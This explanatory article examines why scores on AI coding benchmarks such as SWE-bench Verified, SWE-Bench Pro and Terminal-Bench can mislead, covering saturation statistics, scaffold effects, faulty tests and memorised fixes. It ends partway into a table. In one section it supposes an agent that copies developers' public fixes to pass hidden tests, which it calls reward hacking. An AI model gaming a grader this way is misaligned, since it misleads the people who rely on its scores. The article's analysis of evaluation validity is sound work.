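# Validity threats to AI coding and capability benchmarks: saturation, reward hacking and missing execution traces

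## What a coding benchmark score is meant to show

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic grader. To get a score, someone runs an AI agent (a language model that can act, for instance by opening files and running commands) on every task and reports the share it passes. In the benchmarks that AI companies quote most, the tasks come from real open-source projects, and the headline number is the resolve rate, which is the percentage of tasks that the grader marks as solved. Readers take this number as a measure of how well the agent can do software engineering, but how accurately it measures that depends on the tasks, the conditions of the run and the grading.

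### One task, from issue to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format that later benchmarks kept. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Users open issues to report bugs or request features. Developers submit solutions as pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers merge the ones they accept. Many pull requests include both a code change and new tests, which are short programs that check the change. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, changed the test files and ran without installation errors. At least one test also had to fail before the fix and pass after it. These filters left 2,294 tasks.

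One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood just before the fix. It does not receive the developer's code change, known as the reference patch or gold patch, or the tests that came with it. The patch and tests are both public, however. The dataset that SWE-bench distributes includes the reference patch in a separate field, with a note asking anyone trying to solve the problem not to look at it.

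The agent explores the code, edits it, and submits a patch, which is a list of the lines to add and remove. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests, which the agent never sees. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the SymPy task, the relevant line checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. A patch that stopped the crash by making `kernS` return nothing would fail the comparison. If a patch returned the right expression here but a wrong one for some other input, it would fail the second group, provided that an existing test covers that input.

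The grader runs tests on the agent's patch rather than comparing it with the reference patch, so a quite different fix can pass. In practice, the tests alone define "correct". They can distinguish a correct fix from a nearly correct one. In 2023 SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, attempted an issue from the documentation generator Sphinx, in which a heading was badly formatted when a certain setting was on. The model edited the right function but wrote it as though the setting were always on, so the patch failed a test that runs with the setting off.

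Much of the difficulty is finding where to edit. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, but the average reference patch adds or removes only 33 lines.

### Four benchmarks in three years

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Top score reported at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 12 Python projects | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
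| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | Human-screened subset of SWE-bench | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | September 2025 | 731 | 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript/TypeScript | 23.3% (GPT-5) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | Revision of Pro's public set | 99.4% (Claude Opus 5) |

Both the tasks and the way systems work on them change from row to row, so the last column is not a single trend line. Claude 2 wrote its patches from a handful of files that a search program had picked out, whereas the recent systems explore the code themselves.

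Each later benchmark was designed to address a complaint about the previous one. OpenAI suspected that some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, and that these tasks made models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each one. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer reported a serious problem, then selected 500 of those that remained. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and twice that on the 500. Most of the 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

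A year later the leading models were passing 70% of Verified. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a successor meant to be harder, more varied and less prone to contamination, in which a model sees a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. According to the company's page for the benchmark, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, reference patches average 107 lines across four files, and human experts rewrite each issue into a problem statement with explicit requirements. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, Scale keeps 858 for its own use, and 276 come from the private code of startups. Published scores nearly always refer to the public set, where OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise in scores from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

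OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and withdrew its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro in July. Dan, Da and colleagues released the current revision of Pro that October, after repairing or discarding about two thirds of the public tasks (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026).

### Model, scaffold and harness

Leaderboards usually list a score beside a model's name, but a model needs other software to do things like open a file. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the scaffold and the harness. The model produces text. The scaffold consists of the tools, prompts and control loop that turn the model into an agent. It presents the task, executes the model's commands, feeds back the results and stops the run. The harness is the infrastructure that hosts the agent's environment, runs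 it and grades the result.

Changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of tasks in a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Two years later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found smaller but still large differences in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which compares OpenAI's models under Terminus-2, a bare command-line scaffold, and Codex, OpenAI's own. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 38.3% to 50.7% and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano's from 37.4% to 52.1%, so mini leads under Terminus-2 and nano leads under Codex. Both leads are too small to show which model is better, but a buyer who saw only one ranking would not know that the other scaffold reverses it.

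The scaffold's effect varies by model. Dan and colleagues ran three models on Pro V2 under three scaffolds each, and the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models score above 95% under every scaffold, so their scores could not vary much.

The harness also contributes to the score, usually less visibly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research group runs only the 484 of Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. In the Pro V2 study, two scaffolds supplied a version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. In 13 of 5,778 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with the scaffold's version, the grader crashed on it, and the run counted as a failure. That share is trivial, but the leader in the Pro V2 table is only four failed tasks short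 of a perfect score.

Dan and colleagues report results per "system", meaning a model at a given effort setting in a given scaffold. The official SWE-bench leaderboards instead offer a view in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold. This makes models easier to compare but may underrate a model whose developer trained it to work with different tools.

### Who relies on the scores

The most public use of benchmark scores is in model launches. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Verified became "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, traces the scores through sales decks and executive briefings to purchasing decisions. It cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external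 benchmark scores had become a routine input to choosing a model. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees 70% on Verified in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around a model that is supposed to sort incoming bug reports. Some companies instead build their own benchmark to choose models. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes the one used by Replit, a platform where users create software by instructing an agent.

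The scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking capabilities that could make a model dangerous. In 2024, the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of several tests for it. In July 2026, OpenAI still said that deployment and safety decisions depend on accurate measurement of this kind. The Center for AI Safety tracks Pro on a public dashboard to give discussions of AI risk a factual basis.

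A buyer loses money when a benchmark score is too high. For a safety team, a score that is too low may be worse, because a model could cross a risk threshold without anyone noticing. Underestimation of this kind prompted OpenAI to build SWE-bench Verified.

### From score to ability, and from ability to use

All these uses require inferences beyond the count of grades. Kirgis and colleagues describe a chain of inferences from the score to the agent's capability, from capability to usefulness in real work, and from capability to safe deployment. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Internal validity concerns the first link and is high when agents with high scores have the ability and agents with low scores lack it. External validity concerns the second link, whether the ability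 carries over to the setting where people will use the agent.

The border between the two depends on what the score is supposed to measure, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Each run on Pro V2 had a 50-minute limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached it in 78 runs and still passed 65 of them. More time might have turned the other 13 into passes, raising the score by up to two percentage points. The limit is a flaw in the measurement if the score is meant to show what the model can do at all, but the score is right if it is meant to show what this system does in 50 minutes. In that case, the open question is whether real users would wait longer.

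The second link can fail even when the first holds. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would refuse to merge half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. Catasta describes a similar gap in Replit's benchmark, where agents build 17 complete web products and a second agent tests each one in a browser by following written plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, yet at most 65% of their builds worked in full. Much of this gap arises because a product must pass every plan to work in full. The 544 plans average 32 per product, and if each had an independent 98% chance of passing, a product would pass all 32 only about 52% of the time (0.98^32). The lower figure is more relevant to a customer who needs the whole product to work.

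The first link is more basic, because a score that does not reflect ability on the benchmark's own tasks is unlikely to predict ability elsewhere. Suppose agent A scores 96% and agent B scores 94% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and a reader concludes that A is the better programmer.

The scores may be too close to support that conclusion. Agents do not solve exactly the same tasks every time, so a second run could easily put B ahead. This is saturation, where top models score near the benchmark's ceiling and cannot be told apart statistically. The ceiling may be below 100% if some tasks have a task defect, which is a fault in the instruction, tests or environment that causes a correct solution to fail or an incorrect one to pass. For example, a test might require a function name the issue never mentions. If three of the tasks have defects like this, an honest agent may have no way to score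 above 97%.

Or suppose that on ten tasks A could not work out a fix, so it found the developer's own fix in the project's public repository and copied it. The copied code is correct, so it passes the hidden tests. But this is reward hacking, which means earning a score without performing the intended task. This form of reward hacking is answer retrieval, which means finding an existing fix during the run instead of deriving one. In a sealed run, which blocks access to the open web and the project's later history, A would score 86% and B, which copied nothing, would still score 94%. Sealing would not help against contamination, because a model that memorised the fix in training does not need to look it up.

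The reader could discover the copying from A's execution traces, which would show ten downloads. A trace, also called a log, transcript or trajectory, records what the agent received in one run, each step it took and how the grader judged the outcome. If A's developer publishes only the 96% score, an outsider cannot tell whether A wrote all 96 fixes or copied ten of them.

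## Checking whether the benchmark still separates the best models

A reader can check for saturation using only a leaderboard and the number of tasks behind it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the observed ceiling. If the leaders are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A new kind of model may raise scores again on a stagnated benchmark, but a saturated one leaves little room for improvement. LiveBench, a question set that its maintainers regularly update to limit contamination, looks stagnated in the study's data, with its top five models within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%.

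Human performance plays no part in the definition. Models can all outscore people and still differ clearly from one another.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn indistinguishability into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score on the leaderboard, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, both written as fractions. Each score contains some chance error, since a different sample of tasks would have produced a slightly different result. The typical size of that error is the standard error. For a score $s$ on a benchmark of $n$ tasks, it is roughly

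$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much credit a benchmark gets for its size. The errors of the two scores combine into a standard error for the gap between them:

$$SE_{\Delta} \approx \sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}$$

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range $R$, a ratio of signal to noise, and the saturation index $S$ follows from it:

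$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}} \qquad\qquad S = \exp(-R^2)$$

When the gap is very small compared with the noise, $R$ is near 0 and the index is near 1. When the gap is three times the noise, the index is about 0.0001. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation "very high" when the index is 0.9 or more, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, and "very low" below 0.01.

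The textbook formula sets $\alpha = 1$, which counts all 2,500 questions in full. Akhtar and colleagues use 0.5 by default, which reduces the count to 50. The benchmarks they study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the textbook formula, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would nearly always look unsaturated.

The index has no term for the benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench therefore gets an index of 0.99 even though its top score is 79%. A high index shows that the leading models score close together, but the reader has to judge separately whether they are near the ceiling.

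### SWE-Bench Pro V2 worked through

Dan and colleagues report the following scores for Pro V2. Brackets give the 95% interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit the result. The "Hard split" is a subset of 51 difficult tasks.

| Model | All 642 tasks (95% interval) | Hard split | Scaffold and effort setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% (98.4 to 99.8) | 98.0% | Claude Code, xhigh |
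| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% (98.0 to 99.6) | 92.2% | Claude Code, high |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (96.0 to 98.5) | 88.2% | mini-swe-agent, max |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% (95.2 to 98.0) | 90.2% | Codex, high |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (93.8 to 97.0) | 84.3% | mini-swe-agent, max |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% (93.6 to 96.8) | 82.4% | Codex, xhigh |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% (92.9 to 96.3) | 58.8% | mini-swe-agent, high |
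| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% (91.4 to 94.9) | 88.2% | Claude Code, xhigh |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% (90.1 to 94.2) | 86.3% | Codex, xhigh |
| Inkling | 89.9% (87.3 to 92.0) | 56.9% | mini-swe-agent, xhigh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% (84.4 to 89.6) | 52.9% | mini-swe-agent, high |

The best score is 0.994 and the fifth best is 0.956, a gap of 0.038. The two values of $s(1-s)$ are 0.0060 and 0.0421, which add up to 0.0480. With the default exponent, the 642 tasks count as √642, or about 25.3. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.0480/25.3) = 0.0435, so $R$ = 0.038/0.0435 = 0.87 and the index is exp(−0.76) = 0.47. Changing only the exponent gives very different answers:

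| Exponent α | What 642 tasks count as | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21.9 points | 0.17 | 0.97 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 points | 0.87 | 0.47 | Moderate |
| 1 | 642 | 0.9 points | 4.4 | Almost 0 | Very low |

The same five scores can thus receive anything from the top label to the bottom one, depending on the exponent, which has nothing to do with the agents. Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity on their own data. Changing the exponent from its default of 0.5 to 0 or 1 had little effect on the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated, with correlations of about 0.9 with the default ranking. But only 11 of 60 benchmarks kept their label when the exponent was 1, and 14 when it was 0, although most moved to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for judging how saturated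 a single benchmark is.

The 642 tasks come from 11 projects, and an agent that understands one project well may pass many of its tasks together, so there is some reason to count them as fewer than 642. But nothing about the tasks suggests 25 as the right number, and the default exponent can set the threshold for a real difference very high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test of expert knowledge, the top five models in the study spanned 11.4 points. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as statistically similar if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. That threshold is about 18 points with the default exponent and 2.6 points with the textbook formula, so under the default even an 11-point lead would count as noise.

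For a single benchmark, using an exponent of 1 and ignoring the labels is safer. At that exponent, a gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an index of about 0.02, so any higher index means that the usual 95% test finds no significant difference between first and fifth place. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, shows how the labels can mislead. Its top five models span one point. Raising the exponent to 1 lowers its index from 0.92 to 0.14 and its label to "low", but 0.14 is still above 0.02, so the test still cannot separate first place from fifth.

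### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Both systems attempted the same tasks, but the formula, with any exponent, treats their scores as if they had attempted different ones. Comparing the systems task by task is more sensitive. This comparison counts the tasks that only A solved and the tasks that only B solved, and leaves out those that both solved or both failed, since they don't help show which system is better. If the two are equally good, each counted task is like a fair coin toss, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real difference.

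Dan and colleagues made this comparison in their scaffold study. Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks only with the OpenCode scaffold and 6 only with the Pi scaffold. A split this uneven has a p-value of 0.03. The unpaired formula doesn't show a significant difference, because the 1.7-point gap is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or 1.9 points. The result is still modest evidence, since it was one of nine such comparisons and low p-values can turn up by chance.

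The failure counts are enough to compare the two leaders on V2, even without knowing which tasks each one failed. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six. If Fable 5.1 failed the same four tasks as Opus 5 and two more, the tasks that only one system failed split 2 to 0, and the p-value is 0.5. If they had no failures in common, the split is 6 to 4 and the p-value is about 0.75. Whatever the overlap, the result gives no reason to prefer either system.

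By the same reasoning, V2 still separates Opus 5 from the models in third, fourth and fifth place. Kimi K3 failed 16 tasks, which gives a p-value of at most 0.012, and GLM-5.3 failed 28, which gives one below 0.0001. The "moderate" label doesn't show this, or that V2 no longer separates the top two models.

This test allows for luck in individual runs, but more runs would make it more precise. In the scaffold study, each combination of model and scaffold had one counted attempt per task. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in passes and failures, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. Most of the rest was specific to particular runs on particular tasks. One attempt per task is too few to separate luck from the effect of some tasks suiting one system.

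### What sixty benchmarks show about saturation

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from the model reports of large developers. The set includes SWE-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. These counts use the default exponent. The textbook formula has a larger exponent, which lowers the index of every benchmark, so it would give a smaller count than 29. The 29 also include benchmarks like LiveBench, where the top models' scores are close together but below the maximum.

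Akhtar and colleagues name age and test-set size as the two most consistent predictors of saturation, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The researchers suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed test, but say their data cannot establish the cause. Older benchmarks were also written to challenge weaker models, which would produce the same pattern.

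Larger test sets were associated with lower saturation, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. For the same pair of scores, more tasks mean a smaller standard error, a larger $R$ and a lower index. Larger test sets are still useful because they can detect smaller differences between models, but the association doesn't show that they keep the top models apart for longer in any other sense.

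Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable protection from private test sets, and they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. That is a strong conclusion when only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, because so small a sample could easily miss a large benefit. If privacy halved the rate of high saturation from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four private benchmarks would still be highly saturated about a quarter of the time. Privacy is also meant to make contamination harder, and even an uncontaminated benchmark will saturate once models are good enough.

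Several other patterns are hard to separate from age. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they averaged 49 months old, compared with 33 for the multilingual ones. Benchmarks with documented quality problems were also more saturated, but they averaged 52 months old, compared with 31 for the rest. Expert-written benchmarks, however, were less saturated than others of similar age, which makes expert authorship the most promising design choice in the study. One example is ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later instalment, so expert authorship may not delay saturation for long.

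### Slowing scores and harder tasks

People often diagnose saturation from a score history instead of a statistical test. In February 2026, OpenAI observed that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. OpenAI later reported a rise on SWE-Bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is about seven times as fast.

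Slow growth in the top score is weak evidence that a benchmark has reached its ceiling. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 93.9% on Verified, according to CodingFleet, a platform that offers AI coding models. The top score during the slow period was therefore at least 13 points below the highest achievable score, although the later gain could reflect memorised fixes as well as skill. Fast growth doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is useful either, because a score history does not show how far task defects have lowered the ceiling.

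Adding harder tasks can separate the leading models again. For the Hard split of Pro V2, Dan and colleagues looked for tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and kept 51 of the 54 candidates after expert review. Scores on the split range from 52.9% to 98.0%, a spread of 45 points, compared with 12 on the full set. The effect is clearest for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They score almost the same on the other 591 tasks, but on the Hard split Astra solves 46 and Gemini solves 30.

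However, a wider spread does not always mean better separation. Each task on the Hard split is worth two points, so luck has a larger effect on the scores. Opus 5 failed one of the 51 tasks and Kimi K3 failed six, a difference too small to separate them (p ≥ 0.06). The full set does separate them, because most of Kimi K3's failures are on tasks outside the Hard split. Selecting tasks by past failures also biases the scores. Some of those failures were probably bad luck and would not recur in a second run, and the split is hardest by construction for the model families whose failures were used to select it. Engineers also edited 39 of the 51 instructions after the selection, which may have made some of those tasks easier.

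### Terminal-Bench before and after it became harder

Terminal-Bench shows in more detail what happens when maintainers replace a crowded benchmark. In a typical task from version 2.1, the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews, keep it under 150 megabytes and reach 62% accuracy on a hidden test. Version 2.1 came out in May 2026, 3.0 in July and 4.0 in August. Version 4.1 uses the same tasks as 4.0 with updated graders.

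| Version | Tasks | Three highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 89 | Claude Opus 5.5 87.6%, GPT-6 Astra 87.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.8% |
| 3.0 | 74 | Claude Opus 5 42.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 34.6%, Claude Fable 5 34.1% |
| 4.0 | 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% |
| 4.1 | 66 | Copilot Fusion 71.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 65.8% |

The scores for 2.1 come from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which uses one scaffold for nearly every model. Those for 3.0 and 4.1 come from the data company Snorkel AI's page, also titled *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and those for 4.0 from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The rows contain different models, and later versions changed more than difficulty, so a higher score on a new version is not evidence that agents have improved. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on 4.0, after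 Terminal-Bench's maintainers had given every task an eight-hour limit, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight.

Comparing the same models across versions is more informative. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the launch post for the company's own coding model, reports scores for seven models on versions 2.1 and 4. Six of them score between 88.3% and 92.8% on version 2.1, and between 20.3% and 57.9% on version 4. SWE-2 leads on version 2.1 but comes fourth on version 4, 31 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

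Terminal-Bench's maintainers make the same point about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 on version 3.0. The gap grows less relative to the noise, from 0.8 standard errors to 1.7 by the textbook formula, because version 3.0 has fewer tasks and scores near the middle of the scale vary more than scores near the top.

By this index, neither version clearly separates first place from fifth, even the harder 4.0. On the October 2026 leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the top five scores range from 64.8% to 57.9%, which gives an index of 0.92 with the default exponent and 0.51 with the textbook one. The top five on 2.1 in the Vals AI table give 0.96 and 0.71. But the leaders on 4.0 still had about a third of the tasks left to solve, and newer models have already passed them, whereas 2.1 leaves little room for improvement.

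Snorkel AI reports a margin of about three points for each of those scores, which looks much tighter than the index implies. That margin covers only the variation between runs on the same 66 tasks, so it is the right one for judging how the agents do on exactly those tasks. Generalising to similar work also requires allowing for the choice of tasks. For a score of 64.8%, this adds a standard error of about six points.

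The maintainers also check individual tasks for saturation. They call a task saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it on all five attempts, and they removed two such tasks from version 4.0. Removing them saves money and spreads out the percentage scores, but it doesn't make paired comparisons more powerful, because a task that both models always solve favors neither. Only adding new tasks on which good systems differ can increase that power.

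### When saturation is mastery

A benchmark may also saturate because models can now do what it tests. Akhtar and colleagues accept this and regard saturation as a problem only when it hides differences in ability that still exist. Dan and colleagues argue similarly that when the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of V2's correctly graded tasks, that is a finding about those systems, and V2 can still compare the weaker and cheaper ones that most people use. Tied scores also make it easier to compare models on other measures, such as cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both score 58.2% on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, but the full run cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol.

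To show mastery, a developer would need near-perfect scores on tasks with sound grading, in sealed runs repeated often enough to rule out luck. The same systems would also have to do as well on fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty, written after their training ended. V2 meets part of this standard. Its reference patches pass all 642 tasks, at least one frontier system solves each one, and the runs were sealed. But V2 has no fresh tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models, so a model may remember some of them.

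Six models score about 90% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the wide gaps between them on Terminal-Bench 4 show that they are not equally good at working in a terminal. The gaps do not show whether the models differ at the kind of work version 2.1 tests. The newer tasks are harder and cover more fields, so a model could have mastered the older kind of work and still struggle with the rest.

There is stronger evidence of mastery in mathematics than in any of these coding benchmarks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and that the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems. An open problem has no published solution to memorise or look up. The equivalent in software would be a record of agents fixing issues that no developer had fixed, using patches that the projects' maintainers accepted.

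## Checking the tasks: faulty tests, missing requirements and memorised fixes

A top score can stall because the unsolved tasks are faulty. An agent can pass a task because the tests are weak or the model has memorised the fix.

The original SWE-Bench Pro shows that problems with a benchmark's tasks can cause much of a plateau that might look like a limit on what agents can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanies the model, reports scores of 79.2% for Claude Opus 5, 80% for Fable 5 and 81.2% for Fable 5.1. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored above 99% on Pro V2, a version in which Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. Discarding bad tasks cannot explain the whole rise. Fable 5.1 failed about 137 of the original tasks and V2 leaves out only 89, so at least 48 of its failures were on tasks that V2 kept. It failed only six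 tasks on V2. Some of the repairs added missing details to the instructions, which made those tasks easier as well as fairer.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the top score on Verified was rising more slowly. To find out why, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. OpenAI considered the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person.

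The 59% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. That is 82 broken tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the total could be higher, but tasks that o3 solves reliably are less likely to have tests that reject correct work.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests are what OpenAI called "narrow", meaning they accept only one specific implementation. In another 26, the tests are "wide", meaning they check for behaviour the issue does not describe. The other seven tasks had assorted problems.

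The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. A user opened an issue asking for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program, to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that adds type hints to the diagrams but gives its helper a different name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

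The task sympy-18199 has wide tests, which check for fixes that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), where only the remainder after division by p matters. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, x⁵ = 289 (mod 17) has the solution 0, because 289 is 17 × 17. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three, but SWE-bench's task description includes only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

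### How common the faults are

Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain (2025) judged the benchmark much more favourably in Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. They estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed and called that share relatively low. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by extending the rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved.

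OpenAI's estimate of 16.4% is higher because OpenAI examined a larger group of difficult tasks and its reviewers found faults in a larger share of them. These two differences contribute about equally. The total would be 10% of the benchmark if 59.4% of Epoch AI's 85 unsolved tasks were faulty, or if only 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were.

Brand and Denain were also reassured that maintainers had merged every reference patch. A merge is good evidence that the patch works, but it is little evidence of whether the tests would accept other working patches. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page, although the page still includes the earlier estimate.

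An automated study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), covers the tasks that both audits left out. It gave two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the instruction and tests for each task and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that would fail the tests. It flagged a task only if both models answered yes. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in the public set of Pro (35%).

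The 30 best public submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might simply be harder, so this gap alone doesn't show that the tests are at fault. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude loosen the suspect requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also had Claude loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed.

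If every newly passing patch counted as correct, the 30 submissions would gain between 7 and 12 percentage points. These gains are upper limits because some of those patches are probably wrong in ways that the loosened tests no longer check. The same Claude model was both judge and repairer, so the rerun is not a fully independent check on the flags.

A flagged task can still be solvable. Aggarwal and Hu rated 78 of the 117 Verified tasks only mildly overspecified, meaning that the tests accept only one of several reasonable choices, such as the exact wording of an error message. An agent may happen to make the same choice. Some of the 82 tasks in OpenAI's audit must also be solvable, because otherwise no score could exceed 83.6%. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. Even if the model solved every task outside the 82, it must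 have solved at least 51 of the 82. Aggarwal and Hu say that an agent can meet a requirement missing from the issue by guessing it, inferring it from the surrounding code, or remembering it from training.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up Verified in February 2026, it recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited Pro in a similar way. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, based on their instructions, their tests and earlier attempts by models. OpenAI had these reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation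 in July.

The company sorted the faults into four types, two of which are new names for the narrow and wide tests of the earlier audit.

| Defect | Example | Effect on grades |
|---|---|---|
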